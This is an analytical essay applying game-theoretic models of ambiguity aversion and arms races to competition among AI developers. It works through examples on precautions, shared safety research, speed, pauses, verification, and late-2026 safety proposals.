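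For example, suppose d = 3, c = 1, and h is equally likely to take any value from −3 to 1. Only the 25% of countries with h above 0 would be hawkish towards a rival they knew to be dovish, but in equilibrium 50% are hawkish. If instead d = 1, c = 3, and h is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 3, 75% would be hawkish towards a rival they knew to be dovish, but deterrence reduces the share to 50% in equilibrium.

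In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2020), aggression is a strategic complement if conflict causes small losses and striking first brings a large advantage, and a strategic substitute otherwise. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2012), an outside extremist who wants a war can provoke both sides with a public message if actions are complements, but not if they are substitutes.

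These models use ordinary probabilities, so the effect of ambiguity on them is an inference from the neo-additive rule. For either choice, the worst case is a hawkish rival. A pessimist with λ = 0 therefore acts as if the probability of facing a hawk were γ + (1 − γ)p instead of p. In the two examples, this changes the share of hawkish countries as follows:

| γ | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
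| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |

Pessimism would strengthen whichever effect is already present. But if only one side is pessimistic, deterrence also puts that side at a disadvantage. With substitutes, when γ = 0.5 for one country and the other has no doubts, the share of hawkish countries falls to 36% among the doubtful countries and rises to 57% among their confident rivals.

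### How a few aggressors can start an arms race

Fear can spread much more dramatically than in these examples. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), each country decides whether to build new weapons. Building costs a country k, which only that country knows, and brings it a gain g if the rival does not build. An unarmed country loses d if its rival builds. Countries with k below g always build, and the others build only if they think the rival is likely enough to build.

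Suppose that g = 0.1, d = 10 and k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 1.25% of countries would build whatever they expected. But knowing that these countries will build is enough to make 2.8% do so. That makes 4.7% build, then 7.1%, and so on until everyone does. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if

F(k) × d ≥ k for every possible cost k

where F(k) is the share of countries whose cost is at most k. Under this condition, each group that arms is large enough to frighten the next.

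Fear stops spreading if countries with low costs are rare. For example, if F(k) = (k/8)², there is an equilibrium in which only about 0.02% of countries build. Applying the neo-additive rule to this case, again as an inference, suggests that a little pessimism could restart the spread. At γ = 0.1, about 2.8% would build. Once γ exceeds about 0.19, the peaceful equilibrium would disappear and every country would build, even though committed aggressors are as rare as before. As in the stag hunt, a small increase in doubt could make cooperation collapse suddenly.

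Baliga and Sjöström find that non-binding talks can prevent an arms race if committed aggressors are rare enough. In their equilibrium, countries with moderately low costs of building weapons send a tough message, and all others, including the most aggressive, send a friendly one. If both messages are tough, neither country builds weapons, because each has learned that the other is not a committed aggressor. If the messages differ, both build. If both are friendly, only the most aggressive countries build. Countries that send the tough message accept a higher risk of an arms race in return for knowing what their rival will do.

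A friendly message can therefore come from a country that wants peace or from one that hopes to arm unopposed. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and which Hitler did not intend to respect. Most countries in the model still trust a friendly message because deceivers are rare.

Ambiguity-averse countries might still arm after exchanging friendly messages. With g = 0.1 and d = 10, a country with γ = 0.2 would do so if arming cost it less than about 2.1, however few deceivers there were. Talks would then help mainly if they reduced γ, for example by letting each side check what the other was building.

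## What follows for races to develop advanced AI

Several companies and governments are competing to build AI that is more capable than people. They cannot be sure what their rivals will do, and some of them believe that a careless winner could cause a disaster for everyone. The theory of strategic ambiguity seems to fit this situation well, but no published model of an AI race appears to use it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) review earlier models in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and describe none with ambiguity-averse players. This section therefore applies the theory to AI developers rather than reporting findings about them.

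The application to AI races assumes that developers and states face ambiguity about their rivals and dislike it, that their choices are strategic substitutes or complements, and that equilibrium describes how they behave.

### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

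Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is D/η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times the leader's. The leader gives up just enough safety to stop the laggard from overtaking. With η = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

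Better information makes this race more dangerous in many cases. For example, if η = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, thinks a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race. If both teams know they are close, the leader gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

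Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The team with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win, and the decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a lead matters. At m = 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When both sides learn each other's capabilities, rivals that are far apart compete less, while rivals that are close cut safety to try to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

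In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 version of this work assumes that the states know one another's capabilities. The states lack knowledge of the technology, and waiting gives them time to acquire it.

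In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Unlimited racing is an equilibrium unless the danger is high, and lasting restraint is an equilibrium unless the danger is low, so both are possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other notices.

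In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main example, which is a scenario and not a forecast, three labs race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since no lab could then get ahead.

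*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. It suggests that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of victory. The argument concerns uncertainty about the technology and does not show that uncertainty about the rival would have the same effect.

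### Dilemma, stag hunt or Chicken

Pessimism about a rival matters in some of these races and not in others. Suppose two developers each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. A developer that races alone gets 10 and leaves 2 for the other, and two that race get 5 each, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chances of disaster determine which game they are playing:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
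|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of disaster if one races** | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| **Chance of disaster if both race** | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| **Payoff if both hold back** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Payoff from racing alone** | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| **Payoff from holding back alone** | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| **Payoff if both race** | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If racing is fairly safe, it is the dominant strategy, however uncertain a developer is about the other. This is the most discouraging reading of the race, and experimenters have built it into games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice always pays more within each round. But each unsafe choice also adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end, so racing need not be dominant over the whole game. Likewise, even if racing is dominant for a real developer in any one month,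 it may not be once the accumulated risk is counted.

If one racer alone creates great danger and a second adds little, the race is a stag hunt. A developer that expects the other to hold back also holds back if its γ is at most 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range has a similar structure. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing on. Slowing down earns it 0.340 if the rival catches up and keeps racing, but their formulas give 0.370 if the rival slows down too. A leader that expects the rival to slow down would therefore slow down too at any γ up to about 0.83. The limit is high because a leader that misjudges its rival can resume racing and lose little. If the danger is slightly lower, with an effective hazard of 0.8 instead of 0.9, racing earns more and the limit falls to about 0.54.

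The race is a game of Chicken if it is moderately dangerous for one developer to race and severely dangerous for two to race, perhaps because each cuts corners to keep up with the other. Each developer would then prefer to be the only one racing. Pessimism helps in this case. With the payoffs in the table, both developers hold back in equilibrium once γ reaches about 0.77.

Public statements by company leaders do not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development, and that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support. Players in either game would want a joint slowdown, but in a stag hunt they would take part in it, while in a prisoner's dilemma they would break it if nobody were checking.

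### Whether developers face ambiguity and dislike it

Developers can test each other's released models, but they cannot see unreleased ones or know what a rival would do with a decisive lead. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores on a measure of how well its models predict text. He said this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

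Secrecy between states has led to large errors before. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and that the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, the United States had developed 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode shows how costly a mistaken belief about a rival can be, but it is not evidence of ambiguity, since the planners may have held a definite but false belief.

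The premise that developers are averse to ambiguity has less support. No one seems to have measured the attitudes of people who run AI companies. In the laboratory, only a minority of participants were clearly averse to ambiguity, and participants' choices about urns poorly predicted how they played against people. Founders of AI companies may also be unusually optimistic, since a pessimist would be less likely to start such a risky business.

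However, a founder who thinks that only her company can build AI safely is optimistic about her own staff and pessimistic about her rivals. In a race where care is a strategic complement, her pessimism about rivals, rather than her confidence in her staff, would affect how careful she is. Governments and large companies also make decisions through boards, officials and advisers, so a founder's attitude is not the only one that matters.

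Much of the ambiguity concerns the technology itself. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Such doubts can favour restraint. If each developer in the table's prisoner's dilemma gives weight γ to the possibility that disaster is certain if anyone races, racing alone is worth 9(1 − γ). This is less than the 6 from joint restraint once γ exceeds 1/3. But if the rival is racing anyway, the developer faces the danger whatever it does, and racing still has the higher payoff. Above that threshold, the dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice only if the rival also holds back.

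In this example, fear of the technology makes cooperation possible, but doubts about the rival can still prevent it. If the weight on certain disaster is 0.5, a developer that expects the other to hold back will also hold back only if it puts a weight of less than about 0.58 on the rival racing.

Fear of the technology may also fail to restrain anyone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyses firms that still face danger from existing systems after they stop developing new ones. The faster the danger grows as these firms advance, the more it restrains them. A severe but constant danger does not stop them, and raising the danger everywhere prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little left to lose.

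### Care, research, speed and pauses

A race involves several choices, and pessimism about rivals can push them in different directions. The table gives the most plausible classification of each:

| Choice | Usual relationship | Effect of pessimism about rivals | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own precautions | Complements | Less care | One careful developer is enough to prevent disaster |
| Shared safety research | Substitutes | More research | Findings are useful only in combination |
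| Speed | Complements if labs are few or the prize is large | More speed | Many labs compete for a modest prize |
| Joining a pause | Complements | Fewer join | The pause would work without the last members |

**Own precautions.** Suppose that a disaster at either of two developers would harm both. They choose levels of care p and q between 0 and 1, which are also the chances that their systems do not fail. The first developer receives

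u = 4p + 5pq − 5p²

The term 4p is what a developer gains from avoiding its own failures, 5pq is the value of a world in which neither developer fails, and 5p² is the cost of care. The marginal benefit of care, 4 + 5q − 10p, rises with q because a developer has more to protect when the other is careful too. Care is therefore a strategic complement, and it also has a positive externality.

The worst the other developer can do is take no care at all. With λ = 0, the condition for a best response is 4 + 5(1 − γ)q − 10p = 0, and setting p = q gives

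p = 0.8/(1 + γ)

| γ | Care by each developer | Chance that neither fails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 28% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 16% | 1.6 |

The two developers would do best if both took full care, which would give each a payoff of 4. Self-interest alone leaves them short of that, and at γ = 0.5, each developer's doubt about the other more than halves the chance of a safe outcome.

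Optimism does little to restore care. If a developer also gives weight λ to the possibility that the other takes full care, its equilibrium care level is (4 + 5λ)/(5 + 5γ + 5λ). Returning to the original 0.8 requires λ to be four times γ, which is impossible once γ exceeds 0.2 because the two weights cannot add up to more than one.

The result does not depend on this formula. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, the worst a rival can do is drop all its precautions, which makes it more likely to win and its victory more dangerous. With η = 1 and m = 4, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 0.5 when they have no doubts about each other. Applying the neo-additive rule lowers this to 0.43 at γ = 0.5 and 0.32 at γ = 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 57% and then 68%.

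*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a two-player race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A rival that gains a lead by cutting corners therefore gives the other player a reason to cut corners too, which supports classifying care as a complement. The players could see who was ahead, so the result does not show that ambiguity has any effect.

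**Shared safety research.** Now suppose that the two developers look for a way to make their systems safe, and that either can use whatever the other finds. They succeed with probabilities p and q, and the first receives

u = 4(p + q − pq) − 2p²

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The marginal benefit of research is 4(1 − q) − 4p, which falls as q rises, because a second solution adds nothing. Research efforts are strategic substitutes, and the equilibrium level is

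p = 1/(2 − γ)

Without ambiguity, each player chooses 0.5, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. At γ = 0.5, each does more of the work itself because it fears that the other will find nothing. Each chooses 0.67, which is the best level for the two together, and the chance of success rises to 89%.

The same doubts about each other could therefore lead developers to spend more on research that anyone can use and take less care with their own systems. But one developer's research can replace another's only if developers publish what they find and one solution is enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would divert time and money from that research. A government that expects a rival to use its findings only to move faster may keep them secret.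 Secret research is part of each side's own precautions, and pessimism may then discourage it.

**Speed.** Faster development by one lab harms the others, because it adds to the shared danger and reduces their chance of winning. Whether it also makes them want to go faster depends on the prize. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs, Π is the value of the prize and B is what each surviving lab has whether or not it wins. With two labs this always holds, so speeds are complements. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than 3 times B, and with five labs more than 15 times.

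When a rival slows down, a lab becomes more likely to win. If the prize is large, the lab then has more to lose from a catastrophe, so it slows down too. With many labs and a small prize, the stronger effect is that the slowdown moves each of the other labs closer to an even chance of winning, where extra speed makes the most difference, so they speed up.

The rule for complements implies that two labs that fear each other's speed would both go faster, while several labs competing for a modest prize might slow down. But Gan's condition covers only small changes, and a pessimist considers an extreme one. As in the contests of the previous section, a lab that fears falling hopelessly behind gains little from extra speed.

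**Joining a pause.** A developer that pauses alone gives up its lead and leaves most of the danger in place, so joining a pause is worth more to each developer if the others join too. Gan finds that when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the lab achieves much less than a common rule would. In this case joining is a complement, and doubts about whether the others will join discourage it. Joining becomes a substitute when the pause would succeed without one more member. A company that expected all its rivals to pause could then profit by staying out, but fear that the pause might fail without it would give it a reason to join.

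### Few players and no repetition

The levels of care in the examples are equilibrium levels, which require each developer's best estimate of the other to be right. Experience from many past races might correct wrong estimates, but nobody has built superintelligence before. Developers can still learn about each other's ordinary conduct, because they release new models several times a year. But that conduct may not show how a rival would behave with a decisive lead, and a developer may get no second chance to find out.

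Doubt lowers a developer's care even when its best estimate of the other developer's care is wrong. In the example of two developers who each choose a level of care, one that wrongly expects the other to choose 0.3 chooses 0.55 if it has no doubts and about 0.48 at γ = 0.5.

When a race has only a few players, doubts about rivals do not average out as doubts about a crowd can, and one pessimist can change how all the others behave. But a few company heads can also talk to each other, and the same people may deal with each other for years. Many models assume only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the race as a contest between two identical sides, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states might also take part. With each extra participant, a pessimist has one more rival who might be careless to worry about.

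### The proposals of late 2026

Several recent proposals would work only if developers trusted each other to keep to them. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which they describe in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way of keeping people in charge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

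This is the reasoning of a player who would hold back if the others did. In a stag hunt, an agreed limit can help even without penalties because it gives each lab a reason to expect restraint from the rest, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing by itself. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A confident lab in a stag hunt might not need these details, but a pessimistic one would, because its decision depends on the worst that a rival could do.

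That worst case remains fairly bad under the proposed measure, perplexity. This measure, which Pachocki published, scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not cover.

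Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this gap from models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many tests rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall. If this also held for the leading labs, which he considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A lab that fully obeyed the limit could then still fall behind a rival.

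The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, requires less of its members. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but there are no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The alerts resemble shared safety research, since one company's warning is useful to all, and pessimism need not discourage a company from sending them. The testing could reassure signatories about each other. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a pessimistic signatory can still fear the worst from some of the most important participants in the race.

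The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has different members, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, safer labs also race faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, which is still far higher than a common limit on speed could achieve.

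### What verification and transparency would change

Verification can help even if it is incomplete, because it limits what a pessimist has to fear. Suppose that inspectors in the example of two developers can guarantee that each takes a level of care of at least v. The worst case is then v instead of 0, and the equilibrium level is

p = (4 + 5γv)/(5 + 5γ)

At γ = 0.5, a guaranteed minimum of 0.5 raises care from 0.53 to 0.70, and the chance that neither developer fails from 28% to 49%. This minimum is lower than the care either developer actually takes, so the rule doesn't force either to take more and works only by reassuring them.

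Information about capabilities is a less reliable remedy, because developers learn from it how close the race is, but not how careful the others are. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are an example. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, such figures could calm rivals that find they are far apart, but could make a highly decisive race more dangerous if the rivals find they are evenly matched. Fudenberg and Koh still give a reason to disclose unreleased models, since prompt disclosure leaves a firm less time to profit from breaking an agreement.

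Inspections can also make a developer less careful, if they reveal that a rival it expected to be careful is not. Verification therefore works best alongside an agreement that gives developers a reason to reveal careful conduct. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, because each side has a continuing reason to comply.

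Full transparency could harm shared safety research. A developer that knows exactly how much its rivals are spending on it can leave the work to them, as contributors to other public goods do when they see what everyone else gives. Developers would do better to publish all their safety findings than to disclose how much they spend on the research.
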